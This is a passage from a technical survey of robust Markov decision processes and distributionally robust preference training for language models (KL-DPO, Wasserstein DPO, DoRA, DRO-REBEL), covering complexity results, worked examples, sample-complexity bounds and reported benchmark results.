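rounds, each of which evaluates one policy against its worst kernel. What is left is the cost of that evaluation, the adversary's MDP. For $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ sets they show that on the order of $n^3\log^2 n$ iterations suffice at a fixed discount factor. The $L_1$ result is new, and for $L_\infty$ the bound improves on the earlier one by a factor of $n$.

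For $L_p$ sets with an integer $p$ greater than 1, the same paper gives evidence that exact evaluation is hard even when the decision-maker has no choices to make. For example, when $p=2$ and no probability reaches zero, the worst case over an $L_2$ ball lowers the expected value by the radius times the square root of a sum of squares. Exact values can therefore contain square roots, and checking whether a policy meets a threshold can mean deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number. That problem has been open since 1976, with no known polynomial-time algorithm and no proof that it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to verify. A fast algorithm for exact evaluation may still exist, but it would also solve the sum-of-square-roots problem. This hardness result does not apply to approximate solutions.

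*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) considers sets described by linear inequalities, which include $L_1$ sets, $L_\infty$ sets and separate intervals for each probability. In the (s,a)-rectangular case, a policy can be evaluated in polynomial time, and deciding whether some policy reaches a given robust value (the threshold problem) is in NP. Policy iteration takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. For s-rectangular sets, the best upper bound in the paper is PSPACE, the larger class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Pérez also shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem would settle the long-standing open question of whether parity games, a type of game on graphs, can be solved in polynomial time.

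The requirement that the discount factor be fixed matters in practice. In the bound for policy iteration, the factor $\log(1-\gamma)/\log\gamma$ is about 22 at $\gamma=0.9$, about 460 at 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.999. The bound covers the worst case, and policy iteration may well stop much earlier, but it offers little assurance for problems in which the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

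Recent progress on s-rectangular sets has been in speed. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem had solved each state's max-min problem with general-purpose commercial solvers, which limited them to small instances. Ho and colleagues report that, on synthetic and standard benchmark instances, their projection method solves problems with 1-norm, 2-norm, KL and related sets several orders of magnitude faster than such solvers. It is often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving the ordinary MDP. They compare it with a 2021 approach by Derman and co-authors that takes almost the same time as the non-robust problem, partly because it lets the adversary use "probabilities" that are negative or do not add up to one. Its policies can therefore guard against impossible transition kernels.

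## Shared parameters, estimated uncertainty sets and the cost of caution

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the probabilities in each state independently of those in other states. In practice, these probabilities are often linked. If two machines come from the same maker, evidence that one is unreliable suggests that the other may be too, and the first is unlikely to run for years while the second breaks every week. A rectangular set still allows that combination. Pérez notes that restricting the adversary's choices makes the robust value less conservative but harder to compute.

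### One parameter in two states

Grand-Clément gives a small example in which the two treatments lead to different policies. The process starts in state $s_0$ or $s_1$ with probability one half each. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts. One unknown number $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1, governs both states:

- In $s_0$, action $a_1$ pays 1 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise nothing, while $a_2$ always loses 1.
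- In $s_1$, action $a_1$ pays nothing, while $a_2$ is a bet that wins 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 1.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of choosing $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $s_1$. The expected reward is $x(1-p)-(1-x)=x(2-p)-1$ from $s_0$ and $(1-y)(2p-1)$ from $s_1$, so

$$R=\tfrac12\big[x(2-p)-1+(1-y)(2p-1)\big].$$

This is linear in $p$, and the worst case is therefore at $p=0$ or $p=1$:

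$$\min_p R=\min\Big\{x-1+\frac y2,\ \frac{x-y}{2}\Big\}.$$

Both terms rise with $x$, so the best choice is $x=1$. This leaves $\tfrac12\min\{y,1-y\}$, which is largest at $y=\tfrac12$, so the robust value is $1/4$.

Now let the adversary choose $p$ separately in each state. It picks $p=1$ in $s_0$ and $p=0$ in $s_1$, which gives

$$\tfrac12\big[(x-1)+(y-1)\big].$$

The best reply is $x=y=1$, and the robust value falls to 0.

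The loss affects actual earnings as well as the calculated value. The rectangular solution never bets in $s_1$, and if $p=1$ it earns nothing from either starting state, even when the two states share the parameter. Betting half the time earns $1/4$ for every $p$, because a higher $p$ reduces earnings in $s_0$ by as much as it raises them in $s_1$.

The best policy also depends on how the process starts. If it always starts in $s_1$, the worst $p$ is 0 and the only optimal choice is never to bet; betting half the time has a worst-case expected loss of $1/2$. So no policy is best for both the fixed start and the random one, and memory cannot help because only the first action matters. Grand-Clément shows that this conflict comes from random starts. For fixed starting states, a single policy can combine the best policy for each state, using the first state in the history to choose which one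 to follow.

### Learning the parameter along the way

Memory can help the decision-maker when there is a shared parameter, even if the uncertainty set is convex, whereas it gave no advantage for convex s-rectangular sets. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the next state is $s_0$ with probability $p$ regardless of the current state and action. One action gives a reward of 0 if the process stays in its current state and $-1$ if it moves. The other gives a reward of 1 if the process moves and $-1$ if it stays.

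The best stationary policy bets on staying two thirds of the time. Its expected reward is $-1/3$ in every period for every $p$, or about $-3.33$ in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A policy with memory can play the same way for two periods, note which state came up after the first, and from then on bet that this state is the likelier one. If it saw $s_0$, its later expected reward per period is $-(1-p)^2$, and if it saw $s_1$, $-p^2$. Weighted by the chances of seeing each, this is

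$$-p(1-p)^2-(1-p)p^2=-p(1-p)\ \ge\ -\tfrac14,$$

and the guaranteed total rises to about $-2.66$. One observation was enough, because the same $p$ applies everywhere and every transition is evidence about it.

An optimal policy may have to depend on the whole history. But for any tolerance $\epsilon$, some policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum depends on history only for a limited time and is stationary afterwards. That time may grow as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

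### Why evaluating one policy can be NP-hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it could also be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and co-authors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a directed graph contains a loop that visits every vertex exactly once.

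Turn the $n$ vertices into states and leave the decision-maker no choices. The adversary may put any probabilities on the edges of the graph, provided that the probabilities entering each state also add up to one. That proviso ties the states together. The process starts at $s_0$ and earns 1 on each visit there, so the adversary wants to stay away as long as possible. If $\tau$ is the random number of steps before the process returns, the expected return is

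$$\frac{1}{1-\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]}.$$

Under the proviso, the process spends equal time in all the states it keeps visiting. There are at most $n$ of these, so the average of $\tau$ is at most $n$. Since $\gamma^\tau$ is convex in $\tau$, $\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]\ge\gamma^n$. The worst-case return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, with equality only if every trip takes exactly $n$ steps.

A Hamiltonian cycle attains the bound. Conversely, suppose some kernel attains it. By Birkhoff's theorem, the kernel is a weighted average of permutations. If any of these had a loop through $s_0$ shorter than $n$, the process would sometimes come back to $s_0$ in fewer than $n$ steps. Each permutation is therefore a Hamiltonian cycle, so comparing the worst-case return with $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ determines whether the graph has one.

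The proof needs many linked probabilities. With a single shared parameter, as in the two examples above, an analyst can evaluate the policy on a fine grid of parameter values. The grid becomes unmanageable as the number of shared parameters grows.

### Restricted forms of dependence

One way to keep the problem solvable is to limit how often the adversary can depart from the nominal kernel. The "lightning does not strike twice" model allows at most $K$ departures in a run. The decision-maker adds a count of past departures to the state and solves the enlarged problem by the usual dynamic programming. The machine in the previous section has a survival probability of 0.9 that can drop to 0.8. Always running it is worth 5.26 with no bad periods. The guarantee is 4.79 if there can be one bad period, 4.45 with two and 4.20 with three, and it approaches 3.57, the fully adversarial value, as $K$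 grows.

A k-rectangular set generalises this. The probabilities in some states can affect what is possible in others, but they can leave any group of states with at most $k$ different sets of possibilities. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because the probabilities in one state don't affect what is possible in another, and the lightning model has $k=K+1$. The decision-maker then needs at most $k$ copies of each state. Grand-Clément points out that the decision-maker has to observe the transition probabilities themselves, whereas in most applications one sees only the state that followed. Grand-Clément also notes that the construction assumes a finite horizon in which no state occurs twice, and that it is unclear how to extend it to infinite-horizon problems.

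In an r-rectangular set, each row of the transition kernel is a known mixture of $r$ unknown distributions, called factors:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^r u_{sa}(i)\,w^i,\qquad w^i\in\mathcal W^i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}$ are fixed, and the adversary chooses each factor $w^i$ from its own set. Different states can share a factor, so the uncertainty set need not be rectangular. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the problem is still as easy as an (s,a)-rectangular one, because the adversary only tries to lower the expected future value, and the same choice of each factor is worst for every state.

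For the same reason, this kind of sharing does not raise the guarantee. The robust value equals that of the larger (s,a)-rectangular set, and Grand-Clément suggests that working with the rectangular set directly may be easier. When rewards do depend on the next state, the adversary's aims can conflict, as in the $1/4$ example. The betting problem with memory has only one factor, and evaluating a policy is NP-hard in general even with one factor.

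### Building the set from records

The examples so far took the uncertainty set as given. Wiesemann, in *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, describes how to derive one from past states and actions. The analyst first writes down a structural set $\mathcal P_0$ with whatever is known in advance, for instance that two transitions have the same probability. Each kernel $P$ in it has a likelihood $L_n(P)$, the probability of the $n$ recorded steps if $P$ were true. The uncertainty set keeps the kernels that explain the records nearly as well as the best one, $\hat P$:

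$$\mathcal P_n=\{P\in\mathcal P_0:\ \log L_n(P)\ge\log L_n(\hat P)-\delta\}.$$

The cut-off $\delta$ comes from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each free parameter. As the number of records grows, the probability that the set contains the true kernel tends to the level the analyst chose, such as 95 per cent, but only if the policy that produced the records keeps trying every action in every state. This result holds only in the limit, so coverage may be lower in a small sample.

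Suppose the machine's owner has records of 100 periods of running, and the machine survived 90 of them. The 95 per cent set for the survival probability is then about 0.83 to 0.95. Its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many. Running is the robust choice only if the lower end is at least 0.889. If the observed survival rate stays at 90 per cent, the owner needs records of about 3,000 periods to raise the lower end that far. Until then, the robust policy is to maintain the machine, even though running it is optimal under the best estimate.

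Rectangular sets also become more conservative as the number of state-action pairs grows. With 1,000 pairs, each with one unknown probability and its own independent 95 per cent interval, the chance that every interval contains its true value is $0.95^{1000}$, which is practically zero. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the analyst has to widen each interval from about 2 standard errors on either side of the estimate to about 4. The resulting rectangular set includes the kernel in which all 1,000 estimates are wrong by 4 standard errors, each in the harmful direction.

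A single likelihood region for the whole table excludes that kernel at the same level of coverage. If all 1,000 estimates err by the same number of standard errors, that number can be at most about 1.04. One estimate on its own can err by more than 4 standard errors, but all of them cannot do so together. The region is not rectangular, however, so the robust Bellman equation does not generally give its robust value, and analysts who want to use the equation accept the larger rectangular set.

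The guarantee can also hold when the uncertainty set does not contain the true kernel, since a kernel just outside the set can still give the policy a higher return than the worst kernel inside. The robust value may therefore well be a valid lower bound more often than the set contains the true kernel.

All this assumes that the same pairs recur in the records. For a language-model agent that uses tools, the state is the whole text so far, and two runs seldom produce the same text, so most pairs would have one observation or none. Someone applying these methods would have to group texts into coarser states or use a neural network to estimate the values, and Wiesemann remarks that neural-network value estimates largely lack rigorous analysis. Such an agent would also face shared parameters, because an outage at a search service would affect every state from which the agent might call it.

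### How much data a robust policy needs

A radius chosen to cover estimation error shrinks as data accumulate. An analyst may instead fix the radius in advance, to protect against future conditions that differ from those that produced the data. The analyst then uses the data to estimate the centre of the set, and the question is whether finding a good robust policy takes more samples than finding a good ordinary one.

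Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, found that the answer depends on the distance measure. They assume a learner who can sample next states from the nominal kernel for any state-action pair. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, coming within $\epsilon$ of the best ordinary policy takes on the order of $nm/\big((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2\big)$ samples, apart from logarithmic factors. For a total-variation set of radius $\rho$ around each pair, the figure is

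$$\frac{nm}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\epsilon^2}.$$

This is never more than the ordinary figure. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$ it is a tenth as many.

The robust goal sounds harder but needs less data, because errors in the estimated probabilities matter less when the values of good and bad states are closer together. The adversary can always move a probability of $\rho$ to the worst state, which limits the gap between the best and worst values to at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$, or about 9 in this case. Without an adversary, the gap can approach 100.

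Chi-squared sets can have the opposite effect, and solving the robust problem may take far more samples than solving the ordinary one, because these sets magnify rare events. If the estimated probability of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, a chi-squared set of radius 1 lets the adversary raise it to about 1 in 100. The robust value then depends heavily on an event that the learner may have seen once or not at all.

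### Is the robust policy too cautious?

Critics object that robust MDPs treat the environment as an adversary, which it usually is not. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative.

Part of the excess comes from treating every step as a separate worst case. Conditional value at risk, a risk measure that averages the worst outcomes (for example, the worst half), illustrates how large this part can be. Grand-Clément shows that applying it at every step is equivalent to a robust MDP with an (s,a)-rectangular set, whereas applying it once to the total reward gives a set that links the periods and is not rectangular. Suppose ten tosses of a fair coin each pay 1 for heads. The worst half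 of the totals averages 3.77. If the measure is applied to each toss separately, the worst half is always tails and the total is 0, which is absurdly low for someone who cares about the total.

The defence is that the nominal policy can do very badly when its model is wrong, and not only in the worst case. Wiesemann reports results for cart-pole, a standard test in which a controller has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. A policy computed on a grid of 50,625 states kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run:

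| Source of error | Nominal policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser grid of 10,000 states | 2.45 s | 15.77 s |
| Estimated transition probabilities | 4.68 s | 15.76 s |

The robust policies recovered roughly 40 per cent of the performance lost to the errors. This is good evidence that robustness can help on an actual system with no adversary. It is weaker evidence of how much performance caution gives up, because the comparison does not include a robust policy on the accurate grid, where caution could only reduce performance. The result also comes from a single control problem, which is very different from a language-model agent.

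Best-effort policies reduce the return lost to caution only when several policies share the best worst-case return. Abate and colleagues say that one policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high under every kernel in the set and higher under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They recommend a policy that is both robust-optimal and best-effort, prove that one always exists for the s-rectangular sets they study, and find it with little more computation than robust value iteration.

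Their example has two states, and only the second gives a reward, of 1 per period. In the first state, the first action leads to the second state with probability $\xi$ and the second action does so with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If $\xi=0$, the process never leaves the first state and every policy has a value of zero. All policies are therefore robust-optimal, so robust value iteration could return any of them. Only the policy that always takes the second action is best-effort. At a discount factor of 0.9 and $\xi=0.25$, its value is 4.50, compared with 2.90 for always taking the first action.

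This refinement seems unobjectionable, but it only breaks ties. If the first action in the example instead gave a reward of 0.001 each time, its worst-case return would be 0.01 rather than 0, and always taking it would be the only robust-optimal policy. The best-effort criterion would then have no ties to break. If $\xi$ turned out to be 0.5, the decision-maker would have given up about 1.70 to guarantee that 0.01. In the machine example, too, maintaining is the only robust-optimal policy, and an owner who finds it too cautious would have to narrow the interval or abandon the worst-case rule.

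## Training for a shift in prompts or preferences

Robust training for a language model that answers a single prompt lets an adversary choose the distribution of the training data, to guard against a shift in users' prompts or preferences. The adversary chooses the distribution rather than the transitions because answering a single prompt involves no uncertain transitions.

If only the prompts change, a policy that answers every prompt as well as possible is best for every mix of prompts. Robust and ordinary training would therefore reach the same policy, given a flexible enough model and unlimited data. Robust training can help with prompt shift only because, in practice, improving a model's answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others that share the same parameters, and rare prompts come with few comparisons. A change in preferences, by contrast, alters which answer is best.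 If 80 per cent of labellers prefer a short answer and 80 per cent of later users prefer a long one, no policy can match both groups, however large the model.

### The robust DPO objective

Xu and colleagues treat each record $z=(x,y_1,y_2,c)$, made of a prompt, two responses and a label, as one draw from the joint distribution $P^o$ described in the first section. They let the adversary replace $P^o$ with any distribution within the radius:

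$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,D(P,P^o)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss of a single record. The minimum comes first because the aim is to keep the loss low. If $q$ is the probability that the policy's implied Bradley-Terry model assigns to the recorded winner, then $\ell=-\log q$, so a loss of 0.2 means a probability of 82 per cent and a loss of 1.5 means 22 per cent.

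The radius limits the change in the joint distribution as a whole. The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the sum of a term for the prompts, a term for the responses and a term for the labels, so the adversary can use the permitted divergence to shift any of them. It can even use all of it to shift the responses, whose distribution the developers know.

### Weighting comparisons by their loss

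For a KL set around a dataset, the worst distribution has the same exponential form as the worst transition probabilities in the second section, with the sign reversed because the adversary now wants high values:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour high losses. KL-DPO computes these weights, takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, and repeats. Xu and colleagues also subtract the average loss in the exponent, but that term cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one.

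| Loss | Probability of recorded winner | Weight, $\tau=10$ | Weight, $\tau=1$ | Weight, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

At $\tau=1$, the weighted loss is 0.93, compared with an unweighted average of 0.60, and the KL divergence of the weights from uniform is about 0.17.

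Plain DPO already gives more weight to the comparisons the policy gets wrong, since the gradient of a record's loss is proportional to $1-q$. If the four records are otherwise alike, the last one supplies about half of the plain DPO gradient. Reweighting at $\tau=1$ raises its share to about 77 per cent. Reweighting has no effect at the start of training, because the policy equals the reference policy, so every loss is $\log 2$ and all the weights are equal.

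The smallest case of disagreement shows what KL-DPO does when people choose differently. Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, and suppose that 80 per cent of the labels favour A. Ordinary DPO, given a flexible policy, fits $q=0.8$ for A. For a fixed $\tau$, KL-DPO minimises

$$\tau\log\big(0.8\,q^{-1/\tau}+0.2\,(1-q)^{-1/\tau}\big),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=4^{\tau/(1+\tau)}.$$

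This makes $q$ equal to 0.67 at $\tau=1$, 0.53 at $\tau=0.1$, and 0.502 at $\tau=0.005$. The reference policy starts at one half, so KL-DPO hedges against a change of preferences by learning less from contested comparisons.

The robust policy fits the split in the uncertainty set closest to even. Once the radius reaches 0.22, the set contains an even split, and the best robust choice is to leave the odds between A and B as they were before training. This protects the people who prefer B from a model that has moved towards A, but the people who prefer A get no benefit from their majority.

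### Moving the comparisons themselves

A Wasserstein set lets the adversary change the records as well as reweight them. Suppose it shifts record $i$ by a small vector $\delta_i$, and the average of $\|\delta_i\|^2$ may not exceed $\rho^2$. To first order, the average loss rises by the average of $\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\cdot\delta_i$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the largest possible rise is

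$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|^2}.$$

Wasserstein DPO adds this term to the ordinary DPO loss as a penalty, which favours policies whose loss changes little when a record changes slightly. Xu and colleagues rely on a theorem by Gao and co-authors that bounds the difference between the penalised loss and the exact worst-case loss at order $1/n$ if the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

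Text consists of discrete tokens, so this gradient has to be with respect to a continuous substitute, such as token embeddings. The distance between embeddings determines which prompts are neighbours. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, present being able to choose the distance as an advantage, because a designer can build in knowledge of what makes two cases similar. The choice is difficult for text because two prompts that differ only by the word "not" can have similar embeddings but need opposite answers.

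The penalty also gives little protection against changed preferences. A label records which of two responses was preferred, so a small change cannot reverse it. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, an order-two Wasserstein set of radius 0.01 lets the adversary flip at most $0.01^2$ of the labels, or 1 in 10,000. The approximation ignores errors of this order. Wasserstein DPO is therefore better suited to reworded prompts and responses than to a population that prefers different answers, although Xu and colleagues present both of their methods as a remedy for preference shift.

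### Moving a fixed share of the data

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total-variation sets and mainly addresses prompt shift. In each batch, the adversary may move a share $\rho$ of the weight, which it takes from the comparisons with the lowest losses and adds to the one with the highest. With the four losses above and $\rho=0.2$, the weights become 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45, and the weighted loss is 0.86. When $\rho$ is 0.75 or more, the comparison with the highest loss has all the weight.

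They apply this rule when fitting the reward model and again when optimising the policy. In the policy step the adversary reweights prompts, and the current policy writes the responses:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mathcal D:\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathcal D,\mathcal D_{\mathrm{src}})\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

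This covers only prompt shift. The reward step and the paper's robust version of DPO reweight whole comparisons, so their uncertainty sets also allow some changes in which response is preferred.

For the reward model they trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from a collection called Unified-Feedback and tested it on RewardBench, where a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher:

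| Radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best average is only 0.6 points above ordinary training, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, so the difference may be due to chance. In that average, a gain of 4.6 points on reasoning offsets a loss of 2.5 on hard chat. The collapse at large radii is much clearer. At a radius of 1, the reward model learns only from the worst comparison in each batch, and it ranks responses less accurately than chance.

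The results for robust DPO are harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that a worst-case method gives up some performance on the training distribution in return for protection elsewhere. On held-out data from Unified-Feedback, the training dataset, accuracy rose with the radius, from 60.9 per cent under ordinary DPO to 64.5 per cent at a radius of 1. On MT-Bench, which was not part of the training data, it peaked at 64.4 per cent at a radius of 0.4, against 61.1 for ordinary DPO. On HHH Alignment, another outside test, it peaked at 70.6 per cent at a radius of 0.8, against 69.2, and dropped to 64.5 at a radius of 1. These results don't contradict the theory, because the method optimises a loss that differs from accuracy. But since accuracy also improved on the training distribution, part of the benefit probably comes from harder training on difficult examples, which is unrelated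 to a shift.

For policy optimisation, Mandal and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with reweighted advantages. On HHH Alignment, this method scored 68.1 at a radius of 0.1 and between 66.2 and 67.9 at the other radii, compared with 66.9 for ordinary PPO. These differences are small, and no single radius was best on every test.

### Training on machine-written responses

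Developers often save money by having a strong model write or rank the responses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address the shift that this causes. They model the responses to a prompt as a mixture, in which a share $\alpha$ comes from the target distribution $Q_0$ of responses that people would prefer and the rest from other sources:

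$$P(y\mid x)=\alpha\,Q_0(y\mid x)+\sum_i\beta_i\,Q_i(y\mid x).$$

A KL adversary may concentrate on the synthetic part, because badly written or mislabelled responses often have high losses. Their method, DoRA, tries to prevent this with a classifier that estimates the probability $u$ that a response came from the trusted source. The ratio $u/(1-u)$, adjusted for the sizes of the sources, estimates how much likelier the response is under the trusted source than under the other one. DoRA averages these ratios over the responses in a record to get a factor $h_i$, with a cap to keep it from becoming extreme, and minimises

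$$\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\,h_i\ell_i/\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose the record with a loss of 1.5 in the four-record example has a factor of 0.2 and the other three have a factor of 1. At $\lambda=1$, the value used in all the experiments, that record's weight falls from 0.52 to 0.25. The factor also multiplies the record's gradient, so its effective weight is 0.05.

The factor makes the method less conservative than plain KL reweighting, but the guarantee now applies to the rescaled loss. The classifier can rate a record from a person with unusual tastes as just as untypical as a synthetic one, and DoRA would then give less weight to a group that a robust method should protect. In the experiments, the classifier was a small BERT model trained to distinguish the dataset's chosen responses from its rejected ones, so any bias in those labels carries over to the factors.

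On HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, adding DoRA to DPO raised the win rate of a Llama 8B model from 72.9 to 75.4 per cent and cut its loss rate from 23.7 to 20.9. On Mistral 7B the win rate rose from 74.8 to 75.4, well within the reported error of about 1.6 to 1.8 points. Zhu and colleagues state that DoRA had the lowest loss rate of all the methods they compared, which is true for Llama but not for Mistral, where DoRA lost 21.4 per cent of comparisons and Robust DPO, a method for handling wrong labels, lost 20.0.

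### How much data robust DPO needs

Xu and colleagues prove that both of their methods converge as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, under two assumptions. The policy has to be log-linear, which means that

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y)\big)$$

for a known list of features $\psi$ with length at most 1 and parameters $\theta$ with length at most $B$. The comparisons also have to be varied enough to reveal every parameter. Formally, there must be a number $\kappa>0$ such that

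$$\mathbb E_{P}\Big[\big(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\big)^\top\Big]\ \succeq\ \kappa I$$

for every $P$ in the uncertainty set. They call this data coverage. It is unrelated to the coverage condition in the first section.

Let $\theta^*$ minimise the exact Wasserstein robust loss and let $\hat\theta$ minimise the robust loss computed from $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

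$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{K}{c\,\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}},\qquad K=-\log\sigma(-4\beta B),\quad c=\beta^2\sigma(4\beta B)\,\sigma(-4\beta B).$$

The distance itself therefore shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for plain DPO. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for Wasserstein DPO and 4 times as many for plain DPO.

The difference comes from the proofs. For the robust loss, Xu and colleagues show that its value on the data is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its true value. The loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a small excess loss bounds the squared distance to $\theta^*$, and taking the square root turns $n^{-1/2}$ into $n^{-1/4}$. For plain DPO, they can bound the error in the gradient, which bounds the distance directly. This doesn't work for the robust loss because its gradient is not the worst case of the individual gradients.

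The constants are also large. With $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$, $\kappa=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about $20{,}600/\sqrt n$. The squared distance between two parameter vectors of length at most 1 is at most 4, so the bound is uninformative until $n$ exceeds about 27 million. These settings are generous, since $\kappa$ can be 0.1 only with 40 features or fewer. The KL bound has an additional factor that grows exponentially in the largest loss divided by the smallest temperature, and the exponential is $e^{300}$ when the loss is 1.5 and the temperature is 0.005.

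Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, close the gap in the rate for a different training method. REBEL, which Gao and co-authors introduced in 2024, works in rounds. In round $t$ the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the new policy minimises the squared difference between

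$$\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]\quad\text{and}\quad r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimises the worst-case average of this squared difference over an uncertainty set around each round's data. The squared loss has no logistic function in it, so the small constant $c$ disappears from the bound.

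For Wasserstein and KL sets, Sahu and Wells prove that the squared parameter error is of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. This matches the rate of non-robust training, and they conclude that robustness does not reduce statistical efficiency. The proof needs more assumptions than the earlier one. The comparisons must be varied enough in every round, the Wasserstein result needs several regularity conditions on the adversary's problem, and the KL result needs some noise in the observed reward differences. The KL constant is still exponential, so the improved rate helps little in practice at low temperatures.

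For chi-squared sets, they prove only the slower rate and conjecture the faster one. Their article is inconsistent about DPO, since they claim the faster rate for both of Xu and colleagues' methods in the introduction but leave it as a conjecture in the conclusion. So the gap is closed for two forms of REBEL but probably still open for DPO.

Sahu and Wells also identify a missing step in Xu and colleagues' proof. The proof bounds the error of the robust loss at a fixed $\theta$, then applies the bound at $\hat\theta$, which depends on the data. A valid argument has to bound the error for all values of $\theta$ at once, which makes the bound depend on the number of features. Sahu and Wells include this step in their own version of the slower rate.

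### Tests on language models

The most direct test of preference shift uses GPT-2, a small early language model, and a classifier that scores text for emotions. Xu and colleagues labelled pairs of completions with the reward

$$r_\alpha=\alpha\,r_{\text{anger}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{fear}}$$

at $\alpha=0.1$, so that the training labels mostly favoured fear. They then scored the trained models at other values of $\alpha$. Plain DPO did best near the training value and much worse as the weight moved towards anger, while Wasserstein DPO and KL-DPO held steady and beat it under the shift. Sahu and Wells repeated the experiment with 64 held-out prompts. In their version the robust forms of REBEL did better still, and the chi-squared form was the most stable. This is good evidence that the methods do what they are meant to do when the shift follows a known direction, though it is one artificial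 shift in a very small model.

In a larger experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 separate scores for qualities such as honesty and coherence. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores tested, including three not used in training. All these scores come from a single reward model, so they may share its errors.

The headline numbers come from a third experiment. For each prompt in a dataset called HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues had a Llama model write ten responses, used ArmoRM to pick the best and the worst, and trained on that pair. They then ran the models on a public leaderboard of capability tests:

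| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | GPQA | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 3B, Wasserstein DPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3B, KL-DPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 8B, KL-DPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 8B, KL-DPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

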